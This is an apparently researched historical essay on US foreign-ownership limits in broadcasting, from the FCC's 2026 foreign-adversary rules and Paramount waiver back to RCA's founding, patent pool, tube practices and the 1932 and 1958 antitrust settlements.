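Section 310's stock limits are the same for every foreign country, so they apply equally to a Canadian pension fund and a Chinese state company. On the same day in January 2026, the FCC adopted a second set of rules that does distinguish between countries. Akin's *FCC Adopts Expansive New Foreign Adversary Reporting Requirements in Latest Order* lists the Department of Commerce's foreign adversaries: China (with Hong Kong and Macau), Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia and Venezuela under Nicolás Maduro.

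The FCC's *Protecting Our Communications Networks by Promoting Transparency Regarding Foreign Adversary Control* (2026) requires companies to declare whether a foreign adversary owns, controls or directs them. It divides licences and other approvals into three schedules by risk. Broadcasters with five or fewer employees must file only if they are under such control, according to the FCC's *Small Entity Compliance Guide* (2026). The FCC will publish a list of the licence holders that a foreign adversary controls.

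The threshold is much lower than in section 310. A 10 per cent stake can put a company under "foreign adversary control", according to the law-firm alert *FCC Foreign Adversary Control Order Takes Effect June 9*. The company must then name everyone who directly or indirectly holds 5 per cent or more of it, and can lose its licence if it fails to comply. The order took effect on 9 June 2026, but companies did not yet have to file anything because the White House budget office had not finished reviewing the filing requirement.

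These rules require disclosure and set no new ownership limit. Akin notes that the FCC has not said whether or how it will use the information. The FCC went further on undersea cables in August 2025, when it adopted a presumption that companies under adversary control are unfit to hold licences for landing them in the United States. Landing rights, which British cable companies once used against competitors, now help the FCC keep out companies it considers a threat.

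### The Paramount ruling

In September 2026 the FCC allowed foreign investors to own more than 25 per cent of Paramount, which owns the CBS television network and 28 stations. Paramount wanted their money to buy Warner Bros. Discovery, the owner of the news channel CNN. The L.A. Times' *FCC approves foreign owners for a merged Paramount-Warner Bros* (2026) reported that state investment funds from Saudi Arabia, Qatar and Abu Dhabi planned to contribute $24 billion.

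On 17 September the Media Bureau approved 49.5 per cent foreign ownership of the combined company. TV Technology's *FCC's Media Bureau Grants Paramount Foreign Ownership Waiver* puts the three funds' share at 38.5 per cent. The bureau also granted Paramount's request for permission to raise foreign ownership as high as 100 per cent in future.

The bureau's main reason was that the foreign investors would have no votes. The family of Paramount's chief executive, David Ellison, would keep control, and Paramount promised that nobody would interfere with its stations' editorial decisions. The company must return to the FCC before it gives the foreign investors any voting rights. In 1934 Congress had extended the limits to stock that foreigners owned but did not vote. The bureau used its discretion to return to a test based on votes, similar to the one in section 12 in 1927.

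Anna Gomez, the FCC's only Democratic commissioner, argued that an investment this large "secures influence over what gets said and what gets made". She had asked for a vote of the full Commission, but staff made the decision. According to Engadget's *FCC allows Gulf state wealth funds to own nearly half of Paramount-Warner*, the campaign group Free Press objected to any government controlling commercial news media, because governments can use these outlets for propaganda.

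The critics have a point that investors can have influence without votes. A company that hopes to raise more money from an investor has reason to avoid offending it, and a count of votes would not show this. But the funds cannot appoint or dismiss Paramount's managers, whereas British Marconi's shares had let it do so at American Marconi. The funds' influence would depend on how much Paramount needs them after the deal, which an antitrust suit by 12 states has so far kept from closing.

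### Security, investment and competition

The case for the limits has always rested on security. The L.A. Times says that members of Congress wanted to keep hostile foreigners from broadcasting propaganda, particularly in wartime. The FCC now also worries that an adversary with a stake in a network could spy on messages, misroute them or block them. It warns that someone misusing a station's equipment could send false emergency alerts or suppress real ones.

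The owners of the Sayville station could have evaded the naval censors, which illustrates the danger of foreign ownership. Limits on ownership are most useful before a war, when officials may suspect an owner but lack grounds to seize the station.

Limits on foreign ownership do not stop an enemy who can do harm without owning shares. The FCC justifies its new disclosure rules by citing Chinese state-sponsored hackers who broke into at least eight American communications companies, but ownership records would not have kept them out.

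The limits also make it harder for companies to raise money. Commissioner Trusty (2026) wrote in *Statement of Commissioner Olivia Trusty* that the FCC had to recognise the economic benefits of foreign investment while staying alert to threats. In the Paramount case, David Brown of the Media Bureau concluded that access to more capital would strengthen broadcasting, according to Grantham-Philips (2026) in *FCC grants Paramount's indirect ownership request for Gulf funds*. A company that needs foreign money must pay for lawyers and wait for a ruling, a burden that competitors with American backers avoid and that probably falls hardest on small companies.

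Because FCC officials can waive the limit case by case, a company they like may find foreign money easier to obtain. The L.A. Times reported that the FCC's chairman, Brendan Carr, had supported Paramount's takeover and that President Trump and his officials wanted Ellison to control CNN. This does not prove that politics decided the ruling.

Another criticism is that the limits protect established American companies from competition. In 1927 they would have protected RCA, which already met the new terms. British Marconi and Telefunken had the experience to compete with RCA, but the law barred them from running stations in the United States under their own control, whether or not they posed any danger.

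RCA did not owe its position to that law. Howeth traces the company's virtual monopoly of American long-distance wireless to its rights in the Alexanderson alternator, which it obtained in 1919, eight years before Congress limited foreign ownership. The limits also did not stop American companies from competing with RCA, and patents were a much greater obstacle to them.

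## The patent pool and the Navy's loss of influence over RCA

When RCA took over American Marconi's business in November 1919, it could use the Alexanderson alternator but had no right to make or sell triodes. Other American companies held the patents it lacked, but none of them owned enough to build a complete system either. With the Navy's encouragement, RCA and these companies solved the problem by licensing their patents to one another. Within a year, naval officers were complaining about how RCA used its new power.

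### The triode deadlock

A patent lets its owner stop other people from using an invention, but it does not entitle him to make that invention if doing so would also use someone else's patented invention. Making a triode still required permission under both Fleming's patent, which General Electric and RCA now controlled, and De Forest's, which belonged to AT&T. The government's wartime protection had covered only its own orders, so each side could stop the other from making triodes for the public.

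Fleming's patent was due to expire in November 1922, which would have freed AT&T but not General Electric, because De Forest's patents lasted longer. The two companies also had competing claims to many smaller improvements.

Receiver patents were a second obstacle. In 1917 E. P. Edwards of General Electric warned colleagues that the alternator depended on heterodyne reception, without which a station would need about twice the power to cover the same distance. The successor to Fessenden's old company owned the heterodyne patent and turned down General Electric's offer. The United Fruit Company, which used wireless to run its banana trade, owned a patent on a widely used crystal detector. Owen Young, the General Electric vice-president who became RCA's chairman, later told a Senate committee that several companies had patents "but nobody had patents enough to make a system".

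### The Navy's letters of January 1920

In the first week of January 1920, A. J. Hepburn, acting chief of the Navy's engineering bureau, sent similar letters to General Electric and AT&T. Aitken identifies Hooper as their author. According to the letters, some ships now carried only continuous-wave transmitters, and other ships could not receive their signals properly without triode tubes, which nobody could lawfully sell. A ship in distress might therefore be unable to call the nearest vessels. Hepburn asked the companies to reach an agreement that would supply the market with tubes.

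Hooper later gave Congress a more practical reason. The Navy had accepted responsibility for its suppliers' patent infringements during the war, and, he said, "we were afraid that we were getting in pretty deep". If the companies settled their patent disputes, the Navy could buy equipment without taking on that liability.

The letters probably did not cause the settlement. In May 1918 Gerard Swope, then at AT&T's manufacturing arm, Western Electric, had proposed dividing the field with General Electric. General Electric's patent attorney, Albert Davis, was already writing out negotiating principles for Young on 5 January 1920. But the letters were useful to the companies, which knew that dividing markets might break the antitrust laws. AT&T quoted the Navy at length when it announced the deal. The companies also showed their plan to the Attorney General, who would say only that it looked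 like "a good business arrangement".

### Who could make, sell and use what

General Electric and RCA signed the first agreement when RCA was founded in October 1919. The agreement let each company use the other's radio patents without charge. RCA became the only American seller of General Electric's radio equipment and promised not to manufacture any itself, so General Electric bought American Marconi's factory in New Jersey for $500,000.

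The agreement with AT&T, signed on 1 July 1920, was much more complicated. General Electric and RCA received exclusive rights to use both sides' patents in wireless telegraphy. AT&T kept wired telephone service and received exclusive rights in toll radiotelephone service over land. The two sides shared transoceanic telephony. General Electric could make receivers for broadcast news and music, while AT&T believed that it alone could make radiotelephone transmitters for sale. Hardly anyone at the companies expected broadcasting to matter, and the contract left much about it unclear.

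The Navy had appealed to the companies on grounds of safety at sea and had not asked for exclusive territories. Aitken points out that simple licences letting every firm use all the patents would have met its request with less antitrust risk. AT&T later said it would have preferred such licences, but General Electric and RCA insisted on exclusive rights in telegraphy. The companies used the Navy's request as an opportunity to keep one another out of their main markets.

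Young also wanted each partner to own part of RCA and so have a reason to help it succeed. AT&T paid $2.5 million for a million shares. United Fruit joined in March 1921 and invested $1 million. It licensed its patents to the group, received limited rights in return, and dropped a lawsuit left over from American Marconi. General Electric bought half of the United Fruit subsidiary that held the crystal-detector patent.

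Westinghouse, General Electric's main rival in electrical manufacturing, was the last to join the patent pool, after trying to compete with RCA. In 1920 it gained control of the company that owned the heterodyne patent and sent that company's president, Samuel Kintner, to Europe to arrange transatlantic service. A transmitting station was useless without a partner abroad to receive its messages, but Kintner found that RCA's president, Edward Nally, had already signed up the main European operators.

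Hooper had helped Westinghouse because he did not want General Electric to be the Navy's only supplier. In August 1920 the Navy licensed its arc patents to Westinghouse's new radio company in exchange for the right to use heterodyne reception. Westinghouse then bought Edwin Armstrong's patents on two of the most important receiver circuits for $335,000. In November it opened KDKA, a broadcasting station in Pittsburgh, to create a market for receivers. But Westinghouse could not lawfully sell any receiver with a triode, and RCA needed Westinghouse's patents to sell the best receivers lawfully.

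Westinghouse, General Electric and RCA came to terms on 30 June 1921. Westinghouse received two million RCA shares, and RCA took over Westinghouse's radio company. RCA would order 60 per cent of its patented equipment from General Electric and 40 per cent from Westinghouse, apart from items reserved for Western Electric. The negotiators based this split roughly on the two manufacturers' shares of the electrical business. Neither manufacturer could win a larger part of RCA's orders by making a better or cheaper set.

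| Company | Joined | Main patents it contributed | Its part in the arrangement | Approximate share of RCA stock, 1921 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General Electric | October 1919 | Alexanderson alternator | Made 60% of RCA's patented equipment from 1921 | 30% |
| AT&T | July 1920 | De Forest's triode | Kept wire telephony and toll radiotelephony over land | 10% |
| United Fruit | March 1921 | Crystal detector | Received limited rights to the group's patents | 4% |
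| Westinghouse | June 1921 | Heterodyne reception, Armstrong's circuits | Made 40% of RCA's patented equipment | 21% |

RCA sold the equipment and ran the overseas telegraph service. The group now controlled every important American patent on continuous-wave radio, with a few exceptions such as De Forest's right to sell tubes to amateurs. Hooper's attempt to build up a competitor had strengthened Westinghouse's bargaining position when it negotiated its way into the monopoly.

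### Tubes for ships

The agreement of July 1920 made General Electric the only lawful American manufacturer of triodes for public sale, and RCA the only seller. RCA then refused to supply triodes to rival communications companies, or to shipowners unless they leased or bought its equipment or paid for its maintenance service. The Navy had asked for tubes so that any ship could hear any other, but RCA used them to win customers.

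This resembled Marconi's old practice of refusing messages from ships that carried other makers' sets. Howeth blames the former American Marconi officials who filled RCA's senior posts and who, he says, believed that nobody else had a legal right to be in the business. Hooper had suggested that the new company take over American Marconi's staff intact. But any management would have been tempted to do the same, because the agreements gave RCA the only lawful supply of a part its rivals needed.

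Hooper complained to Young on 11 December 1920 that several people at RCA were determined to monopolise radio apparatus. Young replied a month later that Hooper expected too much too soon. On 17 January 1921 Hooper wrote that RCA should sell tubes to anyone, because the extra sales and goodwill would make up for any ship business it lost. He also wanted two strong companies in ship-to-shore service, with shipowners free to choose between them. He wrote that David Sarnoff and others at RCA were instead planning a complete chain of coastal stations on the Marconi model, paid for by a monopoly of ships' equipment. He warned that this policy would lead the Navy to withdraw from any agreements it was then observing. He also objected that RCA's staff had begun telling the Navy what equipment it should have.

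The Navy wrote again to General Electric and AT&T in April 1921, and RCA responded by hinting that it would sue shipping customers who used tubes in other companies' sets. A year later RCA's directors partly relented and agreed to sell equipment to shipowners and competing ship services, but only for messages to or from ships and aircraft. Competitors could lease transmitters of up to 2 kilowatts for their shore stations, at a royalty based on their business. RCA announced in a company magazine that it was "responding to the call of humanitarianism".

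Ordinary buyers also faced restrictions. An advertisement in the October issue of The Wireless Age (1923) offered Cunningham tubes at $6.50 each, licensed only for "amateur, experimental and entertainment use". By then the restrictions were harder to enforce. Fleming's patent had expired, and De Forest was selling tubes under the rights he had kept to supply amateurs, though many of his customers were amateurs only in a loose sense. RCA sued to make him get buyers to promise not to use the tubes commercially, but lost.

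### The naval officer at RCA's board meetings

In April 1919 Hooper and Rear Admiral William Bullard, the Director of Naval Communications, persuaded General Electric's directors not to sell alternators to British Marconi. Naval and company lawyers then drafted a government charter for a new radio company. The Navy would ask Congress to give the company a monopoly of long-distance radio, and a senior naval officer would sit in on its board meetings. According to Howeth, the plan was also for the company to license its patents freely to reputable manufacturers. Daniels declined to sign the charter until he had consulted the Cabinet and Congress, because it appeared to create a monopoly. General Electric went ahead without it, so the Navy had no contract to enforce.

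Only the plan for a naval officer to attend RCA's meetings survived, and it depended on the directors' invitation. RCA's articles allowed the government to take part in the company's affairs as far as the directors judged advisable by vote. In January 1920 the directors asked Wilson to name an officer to present the government's views at meetings of directors and shareholders, and he approved Bullard on the 14th. Neither Howeth nor Aitken mentions a vote, a veto or a right to see documents for Bullard, and the directors could apparently end the arrangement whenever they wished.

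By Howeth's count, Bullard missed only three of the 32 board meetings from January 1920 to 28 July 1931. The 1931 date must be wrong, because Howeth also says that Bullard was dead by 1929, and the Bullard article he cites in the same passage appeared in 1923. According to Aitken, Bullard attended almost every meeting until the Navy posted him to the Far East in July 1921. If 1931 is a misprint for 1921, the board met about every two and a half weeks, which is plausible for a new company.

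The Westinghouse merger showed how little the Navy gained from Bullard's attendance. Before the merger, Young asked Hooper whether he would rather Westinghouse compete with RCA overseas or join it and expose RCA to charges of monopoly. Hooper chose the merger because he thought there was too little overseas traffic for two American companies. But he insisted that the companies compete genuinely for government orders and that Young consult the government officially before closing the deal.

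Young did not consult the Navy about the contracts, which the companies signed while Bullard was still attending board meetings. Yet in September Hooper wrote to Young that press reports of the merger must be at least partly incorrect. Either Bullard did not know what the company was doing or he had not told Hooper, the officer who most needed to know. Young later explained that he had been in Japan and had expected the matter to wait for his return. In November, when RCA and General Electric already had the patents, the stations and the foreign agreements, Hooper urged the Navy to get written promises from them before it handed them "a monopoly of high power communication on a silver platter".

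The Navy could still bargain with its more than 140 patents, which included those on Federal's arc and those the government had confiscated from German companies. It offered licences to any American company that would license its own patents in return. RCA wanted a licence but refused the exchange, so it went without one. The arc patents were worth little to RCA because it already had the alternator.

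### The dispute over China

The Navy made one more attempt to support a competitor to RCA. The Federal Telegraph Company had sold its arc patents to the Navy in 1918. In January 1921 it won a contract to build stations in China, one for traffic across the Pacific and four for messages within the country. China required Federal to own the patents on its equipment. At the State Department's request, the Navy gave the patents back but kept a permanent licence for the government.

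Young preferred to work with foreign companies. In October 1921 RCA had joined British Marconi and the leading French and German companies in a group to develop radio in South America, whose American chairman could veto decisions he thought unfair to a minority. Howeth says that Hooper and Bullard supported this plan. Aitken's evidence suggests that Hooper soon had doubts, because he wanted American-owned stations there and feared that each country's interests would be lost in an international pool. Young proposed a similar group for China, where British, Japanese and Danish companies claimed rights that conflicted with Federal's.

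On 21 December 1921 Hooper briefed Elihu Root, a former senator and one of the American delegates to the Washington naval conference. According to Hooper's own memorandum, he called monopoly "a very bad thing" and said that Federal was RCA's only remaining potential competitor in long-distance radio. About a year earlier, he had approved the Westinghouse merger on the opposite principle. On 22 December Young wrote to the new Secretary of the Navy, Edwin Denby, arguing that RCA should have a monopoly and compete with the cables. He said competition between American stations for overseas traffic would help foreigners at America's expense. Hooper had once justified a single American company in a similar way, because he thought foreign governments could play two companies off against each other.

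Young also told Denby that several departments were making radio policy and that none had authority over the rest. The Navy replied that President Roosevelt had put it in charge of national radio policy in 1904, and that if RCA had taken advice elsewhere, it was "reaping the results" of its actions. Young had the better case, because the 1904 arrangement had left private companies to the Department of Commerce and Labor. By the end of 1921 RCA was turning increasingly to the Department of Commerce, whose secretary, Herbert Hoover, was a friend of Young's.

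The Navy could give Federal patents and diplomatic support, but it had no money to build the stations. Federal was short of funds, and investors were unlikely to buy Chinese bonds while the government was so unstable. In September 1922 Federal and RCA formed a joint company for the Chinese business, and RCA took 70 per cent of it. Obstruction in China and Japanese opposition delayed the stations, and in 1927 RCA settled for relaying messages to Hong Kong through the Philippines.

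Hooper wrote to Young in June 1922 that his disillusionment could make "a sad old man out of a patriotic, enthusiastic lad". He had wanted one strong company to face foreign governments and several companies to compete at home, but both aims depended on the same patents, and he never resolved that conflict. Once RCA had collected the patents to compete abroad, only a legal duty to license them could have preserved competition in the United States, and the Navy had not secured one.

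### Broadcasting and the Federal Trade Commission

Broadcasting brought RCA millions of new customers and also many more critics. Americans bought 100,000 receivers in 1922 and 550,000 in 1923. RCA and its partners could not meet the demand, and by the end of 1922 about 200 other manufacturers were making sets, some without realising they were infringing patents. The public spent $60 million on receivers in 1922, of which only $11 million went to RCA.

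RCA tried to regain the market by using its control of tubes. It dropped distributors who ordered only tubes, since most of those tubes ended up in other companies' sets, and it sued manufacturers whose sets had sockets that fit tubes made for amateurs. Howeth says that public anger over the lawsuits and the refusal to grant licences led the House to order an investigation in 1923. The Federal Trade Commission (1924), the government's competition agency, had already begun an inquiry into a complaint that General Electric and others had set up RCA as a "bogus independent".

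The commission dated its report 1 December 1923. The House had asked it for facts, so it made no recommendations and did not decide whether anyone had broken the law. It found that RCA had a monopoly of radio communication between the United States and foreign countries and would not sell equipment to potential competitors in that business. It also found that a company could hardly operate in radio without a licence under the group's patents. The commission noted that RCA had shown naval officials every cross-licence agreement except the one with Westinghouse.

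Time's *A Radio Monopoly?* summarised the report's finding as a "virtual monopoly in the radio industry". That description was fair for overseas messages and patents, but RCA took less than a fifth of the money spent on receivers in 1922. Aitken thinks the report had its main effect by printing the agreements in full, which let anyone read how the companies had divided the industry.

Broadcasting also divided the partners, since it was both wireless and a kind of telephony. AT&T claimed the sole right to make broadcasting transmitters and to sell airtime, and the others disagreed. AT&T sold its RCA shares in 1922 and early 1923, and at the end of 1923 the two sides put the dispute to a private arbitrator, Roland Boyden. His draft decision of November 1924 favoured RCA's side on almost every point. Although AT&T had signed the agreement, it then obtained an opinion from John W. Davis, a former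 Solicitor General, that the agreement as Boyden interpreted it violated the Sherman Antitrust Act.

To avoid a public court case, AT&T, RCA, General Electric and Westinghouse negotiated new contracts in July 1926. AT&T left broadcasting, sold its New York station to RCA for $1 million and kept the profitable business of connecting stations by wire. The other three companies took broadcasting and wireless telegraphy for themselves.

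RCA meanwhile moved towards licensing its competitors, a policy that Howeth dates to 1927. Manufacturers could now use the group's patents for a royalty that Aitken describes as low. He attributes the change to public pressure, RCA's defeats in court and the threat of antitrust action. Radio manufacturers thus gained, without the Navy's help, something close to the open licensing that it had wanted in 1919. The Federal Trade Commission dropped its 1924 formal complaint against RCA in 1928, but the partners' exclusive agreements remained, and the Justice Department brought its own suit in 1930.

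## The antitrust case and the 1932 consent decree

Naval officers had encouraged the agreements behind RCA, but only Congress could exempt them from the antitrust laws, and it had not chartered RCA. Between 1924 and 1932, the Federal Trade Commission, a group of tube manufacturers and the Justice Department all challenged the agreements.

### The Federal Trade Commission's complaint

Early in 1924, soon after its report to the House, the commission formally accused RCA, General Electric, AT&T, Westinghouse, United Fruit and three related companies of monopoly. Lamm reported in Radio Digest the charge that they had "combined and conspired" to control apparatus, broadcasting, and messages at home and overseas. According to Time's *Radio Monopoly?*, the commission also accused them of trying to keep control after their existing patents ran out. This charge was serious because a patent gave its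 owner a lawful monopoly for only 17 years.

The companies replied that they had acted for the government. In a reply summarised in the newspaper item *A Short History of Radio*, Gerard Swope, by then president of General Electric, described his company as "induced to take the lead" in freeing American radio from foreign control. RCA's pamphlet *Why America Leads In Radio* (1924) credited the company's existence to the "urgent call" of government officials and argued that only a unified American service could match subsidised foreign ones. This was a reasonable defence of RCA's position in overseas messages, but it did not explain why RCA should decide which American manufacturers could buy tubes, a practice the Navy itself had opposed.

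By the time the commission dismissed the complaint against RCA in 1928, the company's new licences for rival set manufacturers had partly addressed it. But a clause about tubes in those licences led to a lawsuit.

### The tube clause

Under paragraph 9 of the licence, a manufacturer had to buy from RCA the tubes "required to make initially operative" each set it built. If a set used five tubes, the first five had to come from RCA, though the owner could later replace them with any make. The basic patents on the tube had expired, so other companies could lawfully make tubes, but the clause kept their tubes out of new sets built by RCA's licensees.

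The receiver of the De Forest company and several other tube manufacturers sued RCA under section 3 of the Clayton Act, a 1914 antitrust law. The section forbids selling goods on condition that the buyer avoid a competitor's goods, where the effect may be to lessen competition substantially. RCA argued that the tube was part of a patented circuit, so the owner of the circuit patents could insist on supplying it. It also pointed out that licensees could buy other tubes for replacements. In *Lord v. Radio Corporation of America* (1928), Judge Hugh Morris of the federal district court in Delaware granted a preliminary injunction against the clause.

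Morris thought this freedom worthless in practice. The licence covered so many patents, with probably hundreds of claims between them, that a manufacturer could rarely be sure a set infringed none of them. Fitting RCA's tubes in every set was safer than risking a lawsuit. RCA and its 25 licensees made about 95 per cent of the country's receivers by the plaintiffs' estimate, and no more than 70 per cent by RCA's.

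RCA appealed to the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, and lost in September. In *Radio Corporation v. Lord* (1928), Judge Davis held that a company could not revive an expired patent on a part "for 17 years more" by including the part in a new patented combination. Judge Buffington dissented, arguing that anyone could sell tubes in the ordinary market, but that a patent owner who let others build its circuit could specify the components, just as it could when building the set itself.

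Morris confirmed his decision after a full hearing. In *Lord v. Radio Corporation of America* (1929), he found that RCA and its licensees had held 62 per cent of the tube field in 1927, and that RCA could destroy nearly all competition in tubes by signing more licences with the same clause. RCA lost another appeal in February 1931, in the Third Circuit's *Radio Corporation of America v. De Forest Radio Co* (1931). Buffington, who had sided with the company three years earlier, wrote the opinion. The Supreme Court let the ruling stand that April.

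The defeat put RCA's stations at risk, because the Radio Act of 1927 provided for cancelling the licences of companies that a court had found guilty of monopoly. Time's *RPA v. RCA* reports that the Federal Radio Commission, which issued the licences, summoned RCA and its subsidiaries to show why they should keep theirs. The American Federation of Labor, the country's main union federation, wanted the commission to cancel them. Representative Reid compared RCA's arguments to Al Capone's. RCA evidently kept its licences, since its subsidiary, the National Broadcasting Company (NBC), was still running networks the next year. But manufacturers were suing RCA for triple damages over the tube clause, which gave it a strong reason to avoid losing another antitrust case.

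### The Justice Department's suit

In 1929 RCA bought the Victor phonograph company and its factories. It wanted to make radios, not just sell those made by General Electric and Westinghouse. In April 1930 the two manufacturers transferred their radio plants and manufacturing rights to RCA in exchange for about 6.6 million new RCA shares. *Big Business and Radio* (Archer, 1939) reports that the deal also cancelled $32 million of RCA's debt and let it keep all the royalties from licensing the group's patents, up from 60 per cent. Time's *Deals in Radio* reports that the new shares gave General Electric and Westinghouse a majority of RCA's stock, and that Senator Clarence Dill demanded an investigation.

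On 13 May 1930, three weeks after the companies signed a new contract, the Justice Department sued RCA, General Electric, Westinghouse and AT&T under the Sherman Act of 1890, which forbids monopolies and agreements in restraint of trade. The suit challenged both the new contract and the original ones of 1919 to 1921.

The department's main objection was to exclusive licences, which barred AT&T, for example, from entering wireless telegraphy even with its own inventions. Owning patents does not entitle competitors to divide an industry by promising to stay out of each other's markets. The shareholdings made competition even less likely, because General Electric and Westinghouse jointly controlled RCA, had representatives on its board, and would reduce the value of their own shares by taking business from it.

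In their answers, the companies argued that they had removed a restraint on trade by ending the patent deadlock. The Supreme Court strengthened their position in April 1931, when it reversed a decision against gasoline companies that had pooled their patents. The companies' argument justified sharing patents but was a much weaker defence of exclusive licences.

In October 1931 Owen Young wrote to the Attorney General on behalf of the companies, emphasising competition in the industry. He put RCA's share at less than 20 per cent of receiver sales and less than 40 per cent of tube sales, and blamed "ruinous competition" for idle factories. But RCA collected royalties on many of its competitors' sets, so its share of sales understated its power over the industry.

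The Navy's role in founding RCA helped the companies only a little. After settlement talks in June 1931, the Justice Department announced that it had found nothing illegal in General Electric's formation of RCA in 1919. The department could therefore attack the exclusive contracts, which the Navy had not requested, without condemning the formation of RCA, which naval officers had most directly encouraged.

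The talks failed. The department wanted General Electric and Westinghouse to sell their RCA stock and suggested an open patent pool, but the companies refused. In December AT&T, which no longer owned RCA shares, tried to get out of the suit by giving three years' notice that it would end its cross-licence. The court dismissed the case against AT&T on the day of the final settlement.

The other companies were due to go on trial on 15 November 1932, in the middle of the Depression. David Sarnoff, RCA's president since 1930, negotiated with his company's two largest shareholders over how to separate. The department gave him an unexpected advantage by agreeing that no settlement should cripple RCA. After a meeting on Sunday 13 November that lasted far into the night, the companies agreed on nearly everything, and the court postponed the trial for a week. Archer, who worked from files that Sarnoff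 opened to him, gives Sarnoff most of the credit.

### What the decree required

Judge John Nields signed the consent decree on 21 November 1932. The court heard no testimony and did not rule on whether anyone had broken the law. RCA (1932) told its shareholders that it had not broken the law "in fact or intent" and had settled to avoid the waste of further litigation.

The consent decree in *United States v. Radio Corporation of America et al* (1932), from the federal district court in Delaware, gave General Electric and Westinghouse three months to distribute about half of their RCA common shares to their own shareholders and three years to dispose of the rest. They could not sell more than 150,000 common shares to any one buyer, which kept them from handing control to a new owner. Until they had disposed of all the shares, they had to let RCA's executive committee vote the remaining ones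 in elections of directors and on ordinary business. They could not buy RCA stock again without the court's permission.

General Electric's directors voted to give shareholders one RCA share for every six General Electric shares they held, according to the trade newsletter item *General Electric Gives Up RCA Stock* (1932). At first, many of the same people owned both companies, but they were free to sell their RCA shares, and General Electric's management could no longer use those shares to control RCA.

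The decree gave everyone from General Electric and Westinghouse who sat on the boards of RCA or its subsidiaries ten days to resign. But Young and Andrew Robertson, the chairman of Westinghouse, could stay for up to five months if RCA wanted them.

The decree's patent terms covered eight agreements, from General Electric's first contract with RCA in 1919 to the manufacturing deal of 1930. The companies could no longer treat any licence in these agreements as exclusive, or enforce any provision that limited a party's right to enter any business or to use its own patents as it wished. The court also forbade them to restrain trade in future by exchanging exclusive licences, dividing fields or territories, or restricting one another's freedom to grant licences. They could still buy and sell patents and hold exclusive rights, unless this was part of a plan to restrain trade illegally.

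RCA's agreements with foreign companies and governments stayed in force. The court gave the defendants two and a half years to renegotiate these agreements to meet the Justice Department's objections, and could hold a trial on that part of the case afterward. The decree therefore had the least effect on RCA's overseas service, the business for which the Navy had wanted a single American company.

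### Did the decree break up the patent pool?

The decree separated RCA from its owners and ended the exclusive fields, but it did not break up the pool of patents. On the same day, the companies signed new contracts, which the Justice Department had examined and approved. The contracts let RCA continue to license its own patents and those of General Electric, Westinghouse and AT&T to other manufacturers, and keep all the royalties. General Electric and Westinghouse could also license their own patents separately, so a set manufacturer could either bargain with each owner or license all the patents from RCA at once. This arrangement was compatible with the decree's ban on restricting each owner's freedom because RCA's right to license the others' patents was no longer exclusive.

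Although the decree gave General Electric and Westinghouse the right to compete with RCA, the new contracts required them to wait two and a half years before making competing receivers and receiving tubes, and then to pay RCA the usual royalties. RCA gained the right to make transmitters. The two manufacturers also cancelled $8.9 million of the $17.9 million RCA owed them, and took an office building and RCA bonds for the rest. Archer, who was sympathetic to RCA, concludes that it gained more from the settlement than anyone else, and the terms support his conclusion.

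The decree probably did less to help new competitors enter the market than EBSCO's modern overview, *Antitrust Prosecution Forces RCA to Restructure*, suggests. RCA was already licensing other companies to sell sets and, from 1929, tubes. Time counted 34 licensed set manufacturers and 14 tube manufacturers. As Archer points out, the end of exclusivity added only two licensees, General Electric and Westinghouse, though they were much larger than most of the others.

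### Package licensing and the settlement of 1958

The government's next case mainly targeted RCA's combined licence. By the 1950s, as Time reported, RCA held some 10,000 rights to radio and television patents, and its competitors paid it royalties on almost every set they made. The Justice Department's civil suit challenged this "package licensing" but did not accuse RCA of monopolising the manufacture of sets.

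The package could weaken competition even though anyone could buy it. A manufacturer that already paid for thousands of patents had less reason to pay an independent inventor for an alternative, or to develop one itself. Long after the decree, the set manufacturer Zenith still regarded the patents of RCA, General Electric and AT&T's Western Electric as a pool, and it challenged these "pooled patents" in *Zenith Radio Corporation*, a case in the Delaware court.

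A federal grand jury also indicted RCA on criminal charges. Time reported that the jury named General Electric, Westinghouse and AT&T as co-conspirators for letting RCA license their patents along with its own, but did not make them defendants. The Justice Department had accepted that arrangement in 1932. It had also examined a replacement cross-licence with AT&T, known as B-2, and stated that it "finds no objection". Broadcasting reported that, in a separate case against AT&T, the department charged that the B-2 agreement, evidently the same one, divided the electronics market among the four companies.

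RCA settled the civil suit in 1958. Time reported that it agreed to put about 100 colour-television patents into a royalty-free pool and to license at least 12,000 other existing patents free to anyone. Companies that chose not to join the pool could still license RCA's colour patents for a reasonable royalty. For ten years, RCA had to license any new radio patents on reasonable terms.

The 1958 settlement restricted RCA's package licensing. According to Television Digest (1958), RCA could no longer make a manufacturer take one patent in order to get another, or charge the same rate for a few patents as for many if their value differed. Licensees could challenge a patent's validity without giving up their licence, and could drop patents they did not need and renegotiate the royalty. RCA also needed the court's approval to acquire exclusive licences to other companies' American patents or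 the right to license those patents to others. The package had depended on that right since 1932, so the 1958 settlement fits the description of breaking up the patent pool better than the 1932 decree does.

In their statement on the settlement, Sarnoff and RCA's president, John Burns, again said that the company had begun "at the request of the United States Navy". The 1932 decree remained in force alongside the new one. The government had tried to have it set aside in *United States v. Radio Corporation of America* (1942). The Delaware court did not end it until 1985, when it issued its *Order Terminating Consent Decree* at RCA's request and with the government's consent.

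## Whether the arrangement achieved its aims

RCA's founders set out their aims most fully in a contract that the Navy and General Electric drafted in May 1919 but Daniels never signed. The contract, which Aitken prints in full, describes a worldwide chain of stations able to compete with any other radio system, with the American part "wholly controlled by American interests" and the rest under American control as far as possible. The Navy also expected better equipment, because the contract would have let it use General Electric's radio patents in its own stations without paying royalties.

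### American control and a share of the traffic

RCA achieved the first aim almost at once. Howeth considers that its takeover of American Marconi's business in November 1919 "effectively eliminated" foreign domination of American radio. This was true of the stations on American soil, but a transatlantic service also needs a station abroad. Before the end of the year, RCA agreed to exchange messages with a partner in London, British Marconi, which the Navy had just removed from the United States.

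The Navy did not keep the Alexanderson alternator out of foreign hands. General Electric built 20 of the 200-kilowatt machines. RCA installed 12 at six stations, and two each went to British Marconi, Poland, Sweden and Brazil. A Japanese company built its own from General Electric's blueprints. But the Navy did deny British Marconi the exclusive use it had wanted. The Marconi companies had been ready to order 24 machines in 1919, and British Marconi received two.

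RCA built up its overseas service quickly. On 1 March 1920 it opened circuits to Britain and, through Hawaii, to Japan. By the end of the year it had added Norway, Germany and France, so an American could send a telegram to Berlin without it passing through British hands. In 1922 Radio Broadcast reported RCA's claim that it carried 20 per cent of the message traffic between the United States and Europe. The company may have exaggerated, but no American firm had offered a dependable commercial link with Europe before the war.

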